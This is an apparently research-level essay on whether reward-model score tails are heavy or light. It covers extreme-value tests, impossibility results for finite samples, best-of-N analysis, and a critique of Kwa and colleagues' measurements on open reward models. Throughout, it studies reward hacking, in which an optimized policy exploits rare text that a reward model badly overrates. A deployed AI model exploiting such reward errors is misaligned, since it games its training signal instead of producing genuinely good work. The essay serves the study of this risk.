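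The test can also be used to choose the threshold. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) proposes testing a series of thresholds and taking the lowest one above which the fit is adequate. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses a similar rule with 20 candidates, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and uses a plain sample average if none qualifies. The 2016 procedure controls the error rate over the whole series with stopping rules that assume independent tests. Belzile and Davison object that tests on overlapping exceedances aren't independent, although they add that the procedure's actual error rates seem close to the intended ones. They also found that rounding the data changed how often the procedure picked the lowest threshold by about 57 percentage points. Rounding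 creates ties, which also occur in reward scores computed at low numerical precision.

Passing the test means little when m is small, because a small sample has little power to detect a bad fit. The five-check protocol in Zhou therefore also requires a minimum number of exceedances. Even in a large sample, a good fit supports the model only within the range of the data. Belzile and Davison found that a generalized Pareto curve with negative ξ, and therefore a finite maximum, closely matched the quantiles of the normal distribution, which has no maximum, down to tail probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

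### Testing ξ = 0

A likelihood-ratio test compares the full generalized Pareto fit with an exponential fit to the same exceedances. Twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the exceedances are exponential, so a value above 3.84 rejects ξ = 0 at the 5% level.

The test detects a true ξ of 0.1 about 96% of the time with 1,500 exceedances, but only about 42% of the time with 300. Failing to reject at the top 1% is therefore weak evidence against a power law with exponent 10.

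A rejection can also be misleading, because exceedances from a distribution with ξ = 0 are only approximately exponential. Based on the fitted values in the table above, the test would almost always reject for lognormal scores at the top 5%. It would reject nearly as often for normal scores, because their fitted ξ is 4.5 standard errors below zero. For the stretched exponential, it would reject about three times in four at the top 5% and about one in seven at the top 1%.

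### Power law or lognormal?

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives a widely used recipe for deciding whether data follow a power law. The first step is to choose the threshold above which the data are closest to the best-fitting power law. The measure of closeness is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions.

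The analyst then simulates many data sets from the fitted power law and refits each one. The p-value is the fraction of simulated data sets that lie farther from their own fits than the real data does from its fit. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. Estimating the p-value to within 0.01 takes about 2,500 simulated data sets. Samples of 100 were too small for the test to work, because the average p-value for the power law was still above 0.1 when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

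A power law that isn't rejected must still be compared with alternatives such as the lognormal. For each observation, the analyst takes the logarithm of its density under the fitted power law minus the logarithm of its density under the fitted alternative. The sum of these differences, R, is positive if the power law fits better. If s is the standard deviation of the individual differences, R/(s√n) is roughly standard normal when the two models fit equally well, so a value near zero means that the data don't clearly favor either model. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues found that relying on the sign of R alone misclassified too many samples of moderate size. Counting only statistically significant results cut the errors to a few per thousand.

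The recipe has two weaknesses for reward scores. It fits a power law to the scores rather than to exceedances, so, as with the Hill estimator, adding a constant to every score changes the result. According to later theoretical work that Belzile and Davison review, it also tends to choose thresholds that are too high, and its estimate of ξ has a larger error than a Hill estimate with the best k.

### The wrong boundary

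A more basic problem is that the choice between a power law and a lognormal hardly matters for optimization under a KL penalty, because the results on KL divergence depend on whether the tail falls more slowly than every exponential, and both do. The table gives the KL divergence needed to move 1% of the total probability onto responses scoring above 1,000, calculated as it was earlier for the power law and the exponential.

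| Score distribution | Limiting ξ | Hazard slope | Heavy-tailed | KL needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 3 | 0.33 | 0 | yes | 0.15 |
| Standard lognormal | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.21 |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−√t) | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.26 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 9.9 |
| Standard normal | 0 | infinite | no | 5,000 |

The large jump in KL divergence is between the stretched exponential and the exponential, but ξ is zero for both, so a test of whether ξ is positive cannot distinguish them. The test separates the first row from the second, whose KL divergences differ by 0.06 nats.

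So a positive limiting ξ implies a heavy tail, and a negative one implies a light tail because the scores then have a maximum. A limiting ξ of zero implies neither. This is easy to miss because "light" has two meanings. Zhou calls tails with estimates of ξ near zero light, as is common in extreme value theory, but the same paper summarizes the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, in which "heavy" means decaying more slowly than an exponential.

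By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, for every tail with ξ = 0, exceedances divided by σ(u) become exponential as the threshold u rises. The limiting shape is therefore the same for lognormal, exponential and normal scores, and the information that distinguishes them is in how σ(u) changes with u. It grows without limit for the lognormal, roughly like u/ln u, stays constant for the exponential, and shrinks toward zero for the normal, like 1/u. When the hazard changes smoothly and steadily, the tail is heavy if and only if σ(u) grows without limit, and ξ is positive only if σ(u) grows in proportion to u.

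At the thresholds that real samples allow, the error can go the other way too, with a light tail giving a clearly positive ξ. Suppose that 95% of prompts produce exponential scores with scale 1, and 5% produce exponential scores with scale 5. The pooled tail function is

0.95·exp(−t) + 0.05·exp(−t/5)

This tail is light, with a hazard slope of 0.2. But about half of the top 5% of scores come from each group, and the mixture looks heavy. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the mean and variance of these exceedances gives ξ = 0.24, almost the same as the lognormal's 0.25. The stability plot helps here because nearly all of the top 1% of scores come from the wide group. At that threshold, the same calculation gives 0.02 for the mixture and 0.22 for the lognormal.

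### Plots aimed at the exponential boundary

The simplest tool is a log-survival plot. It shows the logarithm of the fraction of scores above t against t itself, on an ordinary scale. An exponential tail gives a straight falling line, a normal tail bends downward, and a heavy tail flattens out. (On the log-log plots common in work on power laws, a straight line means a power law.)

An exponential Q-Q plot shows the same information with the axes swapped. It plots the sorted exceedances against the quantiles of an exponential distribution, so a heavy tail curves upward. Analysts can add an uncertainty band by simulating many exponential samples of the same size.

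The steepness of the log-survival curve between two levels is a local estimate of the hazard slope. If N₁ scores exceed t₁ and N₂ exceed a higher level t₂, the estimate is ln(N₁/N₂)/(t₂ − t₁). It doesn't depend on the zero of the scale, and it has a direct meaning for optimization, since the limiting slope is the KL divergence that each extra point from the far tail requires. (It also governs how fast the best of N scores rises with N.)

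The plot can't show the limiting slope because it ends with the data. In a sample of 30,000 scores from the lognormal, on average 300 exceed 10.2 and 30 exceed 22.0, which gives a slope of 0.20. For the mixture of exponentials, the corresponding levels are 8.2 and 19.6, and the slope is again 0.20. The sampling error in each slope is about 0.015, so this part of the plot can't separate the two distributions. As the probability of exceeding a level falls by another factor of ten, the lognormal's slope falls to 0.12 while the mixture's remains at 0.20, but only about three of the 30,000 scores lie beyond that range.

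The far end of either plot is also noisy. At a level that ten scores exceed, the logarithm of the fraction of scores above it has a standard error of about 0.3. The points beyond that level are even noisier and are strongly correlated, so a chance excess of high scores can bend the whole end of the curve.

Mean-excess plots are also relevant to the exponential boundary. If the mean excess never rises above M, the tail must be light, because the area under the tail function beyond t equals the mean excess at t times P(Y > t). The area therefore shrinks at a relative rate of at least 1/M as t increases, so both the area and the tail function are bounded by multiples of exp(−t/M). It follows that a heavy tail with a finite mean has an unbounded mean excess.

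For the lognormal, the mean excess is 3.4 over the top 5% level, 5.0 over the top 1% level and 8.2 over the top 0.1% level. For the mixture, it is 2.9, 4.9 and 5.0. The plots separate at the top 0.1% level, but with 30 exceedances the standard errors there are about 1.9 and 0.9, so the difference of 3.2 is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

### The Weibull-tail coefficient

Another approach replaces ξ with the Weibull-tail coefficient w, which varies within the ξ = 0 class (*Improvements in the estimation of the Weibull tail coefficient*, 2023). Gardes and Girard (2011), in *Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators*, study tails for which −ln P(X > x) grows like x^(1/w), up to a slowly varying factor. (They write w as θ, but it is the reciprocal of the exponent θ in the tail bounds of Zhang and colleagues.) The coefficient is ½ for the normal distribution, 1 for the exponential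 and gamma distributions, and 2 when P(X > x) = exp(−√x).

A tail is heavy if w is above 1 and light if w is below 1. At exactly 1, the tail type depends on the slowly varying factor. For example, exp(−t) and exp(−t/ln t) both have w = 1, but only the second is heavy-tailed. Lognormal and power-law tails fall outside the family, and for them estimates of w grow without limit as the threshold rises.

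One estimator that Gardes and Girard compare divides the Hill estimate by the value that exponential data would give at the same depth, which is 0.183 for the top 1%. A simpler version multiplies the Hill estimate by ln(n/k). The standard error is w/√k.

The table shows what the first version gives when the sample is so large that noise is negligible.

| Distribution | True w | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top one in a million |
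|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of exponentials | 1 | 2.25 | 1.64 | 1.26 |
| Standard lognormal | none (grows) | 1.85 | 2.16 | 2.88 |
| Power law, exponent 3, plus 10 | none (grows) | 0.72 | 1.51 | 4.58 |

At the top 1%, the estimates are badly wrong in both directions. The power law with 10 added looks as light-tailed as a normal distribution, and the light-tailed mixture looks heavier-tailed than the lognormal. The power law's estimate would be 1.82 without the added 10. The constant alone makes it low, because this estimator inherits the Hill estimator's dependence on where the scale's zero is.

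Bias is a known problem with these estimators, and *Bias-reduced estimators of the Weibull tail-coefficient* (Diebolt, Gardes and colleagues, 2011) proposes a regression method to reduce it. Gardes and Girard show that for normal and gamma tails the best k grows only about as fast as (ln n)², apart from slowly varying factors. The error therefore shrinks roughly like 1/ln n, and halving it requires squaring the sample size. With 30,000 scores, the top 0.1% contains 30 observations and the standard error is 18% of the estimate. That is too large to distinguish the mixture's 1.64 from the shifted power law's 1.51, and the mixture has the higher value despite its lighter tail.

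## Why a finite sample cannot rule out a heavy tail

With 30,000 scores, the estimates in the last section were often too noisy to distinguish one kind of tail from another. More scores reduce the noise, but no finite number can establish that a tail is light, because for any light-tailed distribution and any sample size, some heavy-tailed distribution produces almost exactly the same samples.

### The mixture argument

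Let F be any light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and let G be any heavy-tailed one, such as the power law with exponent 3. Mix them:

H = (1 − δ)·F + δ·G

Each draw from H comes from G with probability δ and from F otherwise, so the tail function of H is at least δ times that of G. Multiplying a tail function by a positive constant doesn't change whether it decays more slowly than every exponential, so H is heavy-tailed for every δ above zero.

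All n draws from H come from F with probability (1 − δ)^n, which is at least 1 − nδ. In that case, the sample has the same distribution as a sample from F. So for any analysis, the probability of any result differs between F and H by at most nδ.

Now take a test that reads n scores and either certifies that the tail is light or declines to. Let c(F) be the probability that it certifies when the scores come from F. Then

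c(H) ≥ (1 − δ)^n·c(F)

If the test wrongly certifies heavy-tailed distributions at most 5% of the time, then c(H) ≤ 0.05, so c(F) ≤ 0.05/(1 − δ)^n. This holds for every δ above zero, and the right-hand side approaches 0.05 as δ shrinks to zero, so c(F) ≤ 0.05. The test therefore certifies a truly light tail at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the scores and certifying 5% of samples at random.

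The proof doesn't depend on how the test works, so it covers Hill plots, likelihood-ratio tests and visual inspection of Q-Q plots. It also applies when an analyst decides after each score whether to draw another. If the analyst stops after N draws, the factor (1 − δ)^n becomes (1 − δ)^N inside an average over samples, and it still tends to 1 as δ shrinks, provided the analyst always stops eventually.

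The same argument works in reverse. Take a heavy-tailed G and replace every score above some level M with M. The result is bounded, and therefore light-tailed. The change affects a sample of n only if a draw exceeds M, which happens with probability at most n·P(X > M). For the power law with exponent 3 and 30,000 draws, a cap at 144 leaves the sample unchanged 99% of the time. Raising the cap makes the probability of any change arbitrarily small, so a test that wrongly certifies a heavy tail at most 5% of the time also certifies a truly heavy tail at most 5% of the time.

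*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives the exact condition for a useful test to exist. The condition is stated in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Lucien Le Cam had shown, under a technical restriction, that a test's rate of detecting the alternative can exceed its false alarm rate by more than ε if and only if the two sets of hypotheses, each enlarged to include all averages of its members, are more than ε apart. Larsson and colleagues remove the restriction. Here the hypotheses are the possible distributions of a whole sample of n scores. The mixture puts a heavy-tailed distribution within nδ of any light-tailed one, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so the distance between the two sets is zero.

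H may be contrived enough to deserve a low prior probability, but then confidence that H is false comes mainly from the prior, not the sample. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% probability to a heavy-tailed component with weight one in a million. If 30,000 scores show no sign of it, the probability falls only to 9.7%. The mixture also doesn't seem very contrived for reward models, since a rare kind of text that the reward model badly overrates is exactly what people worry about.

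### Earlier impossibility results

The argument comes from *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956), which applies it to the mean. The result holds for any class of distributions with finite means that includes every possible mean and contains every mixture of its members. If a test of whether the mean is zero has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every zero-mean distribution in the class, it also detects any nonzero mean at most 5% of the time.

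A finite sample cannot rule out a heavy tail because texts that it will probably miss can still move the mean by any amount. Suppose a reward model's scores average zero, and one text in 100 million is replaced by a text scoring one billion. The mean rises by 10, but a sample of 30,000 texts has only a 0.0003 probability of including one of the replacements.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that, without further assumptions, no upper limit computed from a sample has even a guaranteed 1% chance of exceeding the variance, or the highest value the distribution can produce. The highest score in a sample therefore doesn't bound a reward model's scores. Letting the analyst choose when to stop sampling doesn't help with the most extreme tails either. *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?* (Hawkins, 1997) proved that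 no sequential test that always stops can decide, with arbitrarily high reliability, whether the mean of a nonnegative variable is finite.

A finite sample can bound some properties of a distribution from only one side. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) shows that, without assumptions about a density's shape, a sample can support the claim that the density has at least three modes (peaks) with 95% confidence, but not the claim that it has at most three. This is because a small change to a distribution can add a peak but can't remove a large one. Without such assumptions, a sample can't establish that a tail is heavy or that it is light, because a small change to the distribution can turn either type into the other.

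### Limits on estimating ξ

This is consistent with the earlier result that the Hill estimator converges to ξ. For each power law, the estimate comes close to ξ once the sample is large enough, but how large depends on the distribution, and no single sample size is enough for all of them.

Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, make this precise for tails that approach c·x^(−α). Their estimator converges to α for every such tail, but they note that no single rate of convergence holds for all of them. For example, a tail can follow exponent 3 up to 144 and exponent ½ beyond that, and 30,000 draws would nearly always miss the change.

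Proving a convergence rate requires limiting how far the tail departs from a power law, usually by assuming that the relative departure shrinks at least as fast as x^(−bα) for some positive b. Under this assumption, Hall and Welsh (1984) proved in *Best Attainable Rates of Convergence for Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation* that no estimator's error can shrink faster than n^(−b/(2b+1)) across the whole class, and that simple estimators reach this rate. A variable that follows a power law with exponent 3, shifted by a constant, has b = ⅓, which gives n^(−1/5). The Hill estimator reaches this rate at its best threshold, as given earlier, so no estimator can improve on it across the whole class.

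The proof in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (Novak, 2014) also alters a tail far out and gives explicit numbers for finite samples. For example, suppose one distribution on scores above 1 has exponent 3 throughout, and another has exponent 3 up to about 5.1 and 3.2 beyond. About 230 of 30,000 draws land beyond 5.1, so an estimate of the exponent there has a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the difference between the two exponents. Novak's inequality implies that any estimator of the exponent is wrong by about 0.1 or more at least 19% of the time under one of the two distributions.

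An error of 0.1 in an exponent of 3 is small, so these limits are not very discouraging for well-behaved power laws. Carpentier and Kim prove that b can't always be estimated, even with unlimited data, and that not knowing it multiplies the best possible error by (ln ln n)^(b/(2b+1)), up to constants. That factor is only 1.18 for n = 30,000 and b = ⅓. *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (2015) looks for a simple procedure based on standard estimators that comes close to this limit.

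The assumption about b matters much more than these factors. It links the unobserved part of the tail to the part the sample covers. Novak describes the class of all power-law tails, without such a restriction, as too rich for meaningful inference.

### How deep a sample reaches

If an event has probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n. So if 30,000 draws all miss a region chosen in advance, that region may still have a probability as high as about one in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

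Restricting a language model to an event of probability δ, while keeping the relative probabilities within the event unchanged, produces a distribution with a KL divergence of ln(1/δ) nats from the original model. A sample of n outputs contains, on average, about one instance of an event with probability 1/n, so it reaches a KL divergence of about ln n nats.

That is 10.3 nats for 30,000 draws. A million draws reach 13.8 nats and a billion reach 20.7. Reaching 30 nats would take about 10¹³ draws, or 34 years at 10,000 scores per second. Each extra nat multiplies the number of draws needed by 2.7.

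A policy trained with a KL divergence below ln n can still produce responses outside the region that the sample covers. Moving entirely into a rare event of probability δ takes a divergence of ln(1/δ), but moving there only some of the time takes much less. Suppose the unseen region has probability one in 10,000. A policy can put 1% of its responses there with a divergence of 0.036 nats, 2.3% with 0.1 nats, and 16% with one nat.

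How much that region affects the mean depends on how high its scores are, and the sample contains no information about that. Even 16% of responses would add little to the mean if their scores were only slightly above the highest observed score, but 1% would be enough to raise it substantially if their scores were enormous.

### The same limit for best-of-N

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this result for best-of-N sampling. Instead of score tails, they study Q(u), the average true value of responses at quantile u of the score distribution. At u = 0.99, for example, Q is the average true value of responses that outscore 99% of the others. The expected true value of the best-of-N response is

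V_N = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, taken from u = 0 to 1

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

Their lemma on "invisible tails" compares two reward models whose Q curves agree everywhere except in the top δ of scores. If true values lie in a range of width r, the two values of V_N differ by at most

r·(1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ r·N·δ

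The curve's values in the top δ therefore have almost no effect on V_N until N is near 1/δ. Gui and colleagues show that for any curve Q and any pool size K, there is another curve whose V_N is arbitrarily close to Q's for every N up to K but eventually returns to the average true value of unselected responses. A finite pool of responses is thus not enough to prove that best-of-N keeps improving once N exceeds the pool's size.

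This would hold even if we knew V_N exactly for every N up to K, so it is a stronger claim than that small samples are noisy.

A rare heavy-tailed component in the error produces the same effect. Suppose true value lies between 0 and 1, the error is normal and independent of true value, and we select the highest-scoring of N responses. As N grows, the expected true value of the selected response approaches the maximum. Now suppose that one response in a million has an error drawn from a power law instead. For N up to 10,000, this changes the expected true value by at most 0.01. But as N goes to infinity, the selected response becomes no better on average than a random one, because almost every extreme score comes from a power-law error.

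Simulations by Gui and colleagues show that the effect can appear late even without a separate component. They drew true values uniformly from a bounded range and added errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail exponent equals its degrees of freedom. For each of six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. In theory, best-of-N eventually returns to the average under each of these error distributions.

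With 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, true value rose and then fell within N = 512 at all six correlations. The result with 10 degrees of freedom was borderline. With 30, true value was still rising at N = 512, and the curves showed no sign of the heavy tail.

A finite sample can miss a heavy tail because the advantage over random selection eventually shrinks like N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, and this is slow when ν is large. At N = 512 the factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30, where it would reach 0.08 only at an N of about 3·10³². The advantage starts to fall much earlier than that. A rough rule from Gui and colleagues places its peak near N = 1/P(T > √ν), where T is the t-distributed variable. For ν = 30 this is about 330,000, more than 600 times their largest N. Score-based estimates would also be too imprecise here, since the limiting ξ is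 1/30, only slightly larger than the standard error of 0.026 with 1,500 exceedances.

A better reward model delays the fall but does not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss by about 40%. An evaluation that stops at a fixed N can therefore end before the fall begins, so a good reward model can pass even if its errors are heavy-tailed.

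A fall at N = 330,000 is irrelevant to someone who only uses best-of-16, and a pool much larger than 16 gives good evidence about what will happen at that N. The impossibility of ruling out a heavy tail matters for claims about stronger optimization than the sample covers.

### Finite context and effective heaviness

One reply to the mixture argument is that no test is needed, because a finite context window already guarantees a light tail.

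This is correct but not very useful, because the number of texts is so large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about exp(10,622) strings of length 1,024. Suppose the reference distribution made all of these strings equally likely and one of them scored a million. Although the tail would still be formally light, moving a little probability onto that string would raise the mean score by one point for about every 0.011 nats of KL divergence from the reference distribution. A sample of any feasible size would almost certainly not contain the string.

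Statisticians have studied a similar problem in physical quantities that follow a power law up to some maximum. *Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (Chakrabarty, 2011) calls truncation hard if the number of draws expected beyond the cutoff without truncation grows without limit as the sample grows. Truncation is soft if that number shrinks to zero, and the sample then behaves as if there were no cutoff. For the power law of exponent 3 capped at 144, the expected number is 0.01 in 30,000 draws and 333 in a billion, so the distribution can be treated as heavy-tailed for the smaller sample but not for the larger one. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) proposes tests to distinguish the two cases and a way to estimate the exponent despite the cutoff.

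The practical question is therefore whether high scores require little KL divergence over the range that an optimizer can reach, which Kwa and colleagues call effective heaviness. A sample can give a one-sided answer of the kind that Donoho describes. If 30 of 30,000 responses to a prompt score more than 100 points above the median, then with 95% confidence the probability of such scores is at least 0.0007. Reaching them then requires at most about 0.07 nats of KL divergence per point, so either the reward model is easy to exploit or some responses really are that good.

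A sample can show that a reward model is effectively heavy-tailed, but it can't show that the model isn't, unless something other than the sample limits the scores. Even if no sampled response scores more than 10 points above the median, one response in a million could still score 10,000.

### Assumptions about shape

Inferring the rest of a tail from its observed part certainly requires assumptions about the distribution, but not every plausible assumption is strong enough. This matters for another reply, which is that real distributions are smooth and regular, so the observed part is informative about the rest. On the need for assumptions, Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, start from Bahadur and Savage's result and accept that an informative confidence interval for a mean needs some restriction on the distribution. *Optimal Confidence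 Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites Donoho for the same conclusion about unknown curves.

Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, give a test of tail weight with a guarantee for finite samples. They assume a smooth, steadily decreasing density. Their test divides the range of scores into intervals that each contain the same number of draws, then checks whether the intervals lengthen faster than they would for an exponential distribution.

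These assumptions don't exclude the mixture, because the positive half of a normal distribution and a suitably shifted power law both have smooth, decreasing densities, and so does any mixture of them. Aliakbarpour and colleagues get their guarantee by calling a distribution heavy-tailed only if its hazard falls at some minimum rate over a region with probability at least ρ. The number of draws they need depends on ρ. A mixture with a heavy component much rarer than ρ is neither heavy nor light by their definitions, so the test's guarantee doesn't cover it.

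Their definition also differs from the one used for the KL results. The mixture of exponentials from the previous section, with 5% of prompts on the wider scale, has a hazard rate that falls throughout, so they would classify it as heavy-tailed even though its tail function has an exponential bound.

Stronger assumptions can determine whether the tail is heavy. If scores above a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, estimating ξ from moderately high scores determines the shape of the whole tail. If the hazard never falls, the tail is light. But both assumptions require the far tail to continue the pattern of the near tail, which can't be checked from a finite sample. That seems reasonable for rainfall, where one physical process produces both moderate and extreme values, but less obviously so for a neural network's scores, because unusual text may trigger behavior that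 ordinary text never does.

### A bound from the final normalization layer

For some reward models, the network's weights provide a limit on the score that a finite sample cannot. Meta's Llama models, including the one Starling is built on, apply a normalization layer called RMSNorm after their last transformer block. If the reward head is a linear layer that takes this output directly, which can be checked in the model's code, a short calculation gives the maximum score.

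Let x be the vector of d numbers that enters the normalization layer. RMSNorm divides x by the square root of the average of its squared entries, which gives a vector z whose length is at most √d. It then multiplies each entry of z by a learned gain gᵢ, and the head takes a weighted sum with weights wᵢ and adds a constant b₀:

U = Σ wᵢ·gᵢ·zᵢ + b₀

Write a for the vector with entries wᵢ·gᵢ, and ‖a‖ for its length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

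U ≤ √d·‖a‖ + b₀

Computing the right-hand side requires only the weights. The bound holds for every text of any length, whatever the reference distribution. Models that use LayerNorm instead, such as the open Pythia family, have a similar bound. Because LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries and adds a learned offset to each, this bound uses the length of a after the average of its entries is subtracted from each entry, and adds the head's weighted sum of the offsets.

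The bound helps only if it is small enough relative to the ordinary spread of scores. If z pointed in a random direction, the scores would have a standard deviation of ‖a‖, and the bound would be √d standard deviations above their mean. For d = 4,096, the width of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, that is 64 standard deviations. A trained head probably uses directions in which z varies more than average, which would reduce the number of standard deviations, but that number has to be measured for each reward model.

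A bound of 64 standard deviations excludes the worst theoretical case, in which the mean score grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero, but it excludes little else. A region that 30,000 draws missed may still have a probability of one in 10,000, and one nat of KL divergence is enough to put 16% of responses there. If those responses all scored at the bound, the mean would rise by about 10 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the same divergence under a normal distribution.

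To limit the unseen region's contribution to 1.4 standard deviations, the bound would have to be about 9 standard deviations above the mean. With the bound at 64 standard deviations, the same limit would require more than 10²² draws. The normalization bound is valid, but if the estimate of 64 is roughly right, it is too loose to show that a reward model is effectively light-tailed.

Developers can instead easily impose a tighter limit by clipping scores. This bounds the reward function, which Kwa and colleagues note prevents their catastrophic case. With a cap 5 standard deviations above the mean, the unseen region could add at most about 0.8 standard deviations for one nat of KL divergence. Clipping doesn't reduce errors below the cap, and it gives an excellent response the same score as one that merely reaches the cap, so optimization no longer favors the better response.

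## Tails of scores sampled from open reward models

Sampling can't rule out a heavy tail, but it can describe a real reward model's scores over the range the sample covers. Kwa and colleagues took the first such measurements, on two open reward models that did reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. The models were Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B.

They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens and scored them with both reward models. They also used the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat to write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which they scored with Starling alone. The table summarizes how they describe each plot.

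| Sample | Histogram | Normal Q-Q plot | Exponential Q-Q plot | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | approximately normal | approximately normal | none | none |
| Starling, random tokens | one peak, slight right skew | heavier-tailed than normal | one outlier, fits light or heavy tails | about 0.20 at higher values, fluctuates at lower ones |
| Starling, Llama outputs | left skew | approximately normal | bends downward, as for a light tail | never settles |

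Kwa and colleagues conclude that the first and third samples are light-tailed and that the second is ambiguous. They give the third more weight than the second because Llama 2 7B-chat is a more realistic starting point for training than a source of random tokens.

The paper's text and captions differ in two places. According to the methods section, Llama 7B-chat scored the random tokens, but according to the caption, Starling did. The caption is almost certainly right, since Llama 7B-chat, the model Starling is built on, produces text rather than rewards. The methods section also gives the Llama outputs a fixed length of 133 tokens, while the caption gives 133 as the maximum and adds that each text started with five random tokens. This second difference matters more because, if the caption is right, Llama was continuing random openings rather than answering the kind of prompts that developers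 use in training.

### The Hill reading of 0.20

Taken literally, a ξ of 0.20 means a power law with exponent 5, which is heavy enough for the catastrophic case. But Kwa and colleagues correctly call this value consistent with a light tail, because a standard normal distribution can also give a Hill estimate of 0.20. With 30,000 scores, its expected estimate rises from 0.13 for the top 1% of observations (k = 300) to 0.21 for the top 5% (k = 1,500).

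The estimate is even less informative because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. Normally distributed scores with a mean 0.9 standard deviations below zero would give an expected estimate of 0.20 for the top 1%.

The other plots don't show whether the tail is heavy or light. The normal Q-Q plot suggests that the tail is heavier than normal, but exponential and gamma tails are also heavier than normal, and both are light. The outlier in the exponential Q-Q plot is a single score, which could occur by chance in a sample from an exponential distribution. The gap between the two highest values in such a sample is exponential with the same scale, so it is more than three times the scale in 5% of samples, whatever the sample size.

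Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 5% of the same 30,000 scores would be much more informative. If the scores followed an exact power law with exponent 5, the fitted shape parameter ξ would be about 0.20, with a standard error of 0.03. Normal scores would give about −0.12, roughly ten standard errors lower. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit this distribution or check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

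### Starling on model outputs

The evidence for a light tail is better in the third sample, mainly because the exponential Q-Q plot bends downward, which suggests a tail lighter than an exponential. The Hill plot adds little evidence. Kwa and colleagues argue that it should level off if the tail is heavy, but a power law can also produce a plot that slopes throughout.

A sample of 16,000 texts could entirely miss a region of high scores that has a probability of about one in 5,000. In the two Starling samples, the random sequences were about eight times as long as the longest Llama outputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tail looks heavier because the text is random or because it is long.

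The paper's abstract calls the tails "consistent with light-tailed error", which is a fair description of the plots. The discussion section goes further, stating "we observed that reward models are light-tailed". That is too strong a claim to make from two reward models, only one of which scored text written by a language model.

In earlier experiments, optimizing small reward models too far lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed errors shouldn't have this effect if they are independent of true value, and they think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent. In a footnote they allow for two other explanations. Better search methods might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI reward models used in those experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors even though open ones don't.

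### Earlier claims and later reception

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a May 2024 forum post by the same researchers, makes an earlier version of the claim: open reward models probably don't have heavy-tailed error, because the highest scores found for two of them, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, were below 100. This is weak evidence, because 30,000 draws from a power law with exponent 3 and minimum 1 would all fall below 100 about 97% of the time.

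The post limits its claim to current reward models and predicts that heavy tails are much more likely when rewards depend on real-world outcomes. In the comments, one author expects errors to be heavy-tailed by default and to have heavier tails than true value.

Another commenter argued that if a few responses score high enough to change what a model learns, developers should easily notice them as outliers during training. The authors partly accepted this and changed their statement to say that such a problem could be "difficult" to detect, rather than "impossible". The comment also suggests logging the scores during training, which takes little extra work. A training run scores many responses from the policy as it changes, so the logged scores are a sample from the distributions that the optimizer actually visits, which samples from the starting model cannot provide.

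A review of an earlier post in the series, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, criticizes the assumption that error is independent of true value. The reviewer worries that a proxy can work well in the ordinary situations for which people chose it and fail completely in others. If so, scores for ordinary responses come from the situations where the errors are smallest, and collecting more of them won't reveal the larger errors elsewhere.

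Kwa and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024. In response to reviewers, they added two experiments with artificial heavy-tailed errors. One applied best-of-N to synthetic distributions, and the other trained a small language model on a reward with an added error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They did not measure the tail of another existing reward model in either experiment.

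Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as an example of heavy tails in reward model scores, but it concluded the opposite. They also say that open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. For their own experiments, the researchers create heavy tails, for example by applying a power transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. Best-of-N depends only on the order, so it picks the same response after the transformation, even though the tail has changed type. Under a KL penalty, the size of the scores matters too.

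### Newer reward models, one prompt at a time

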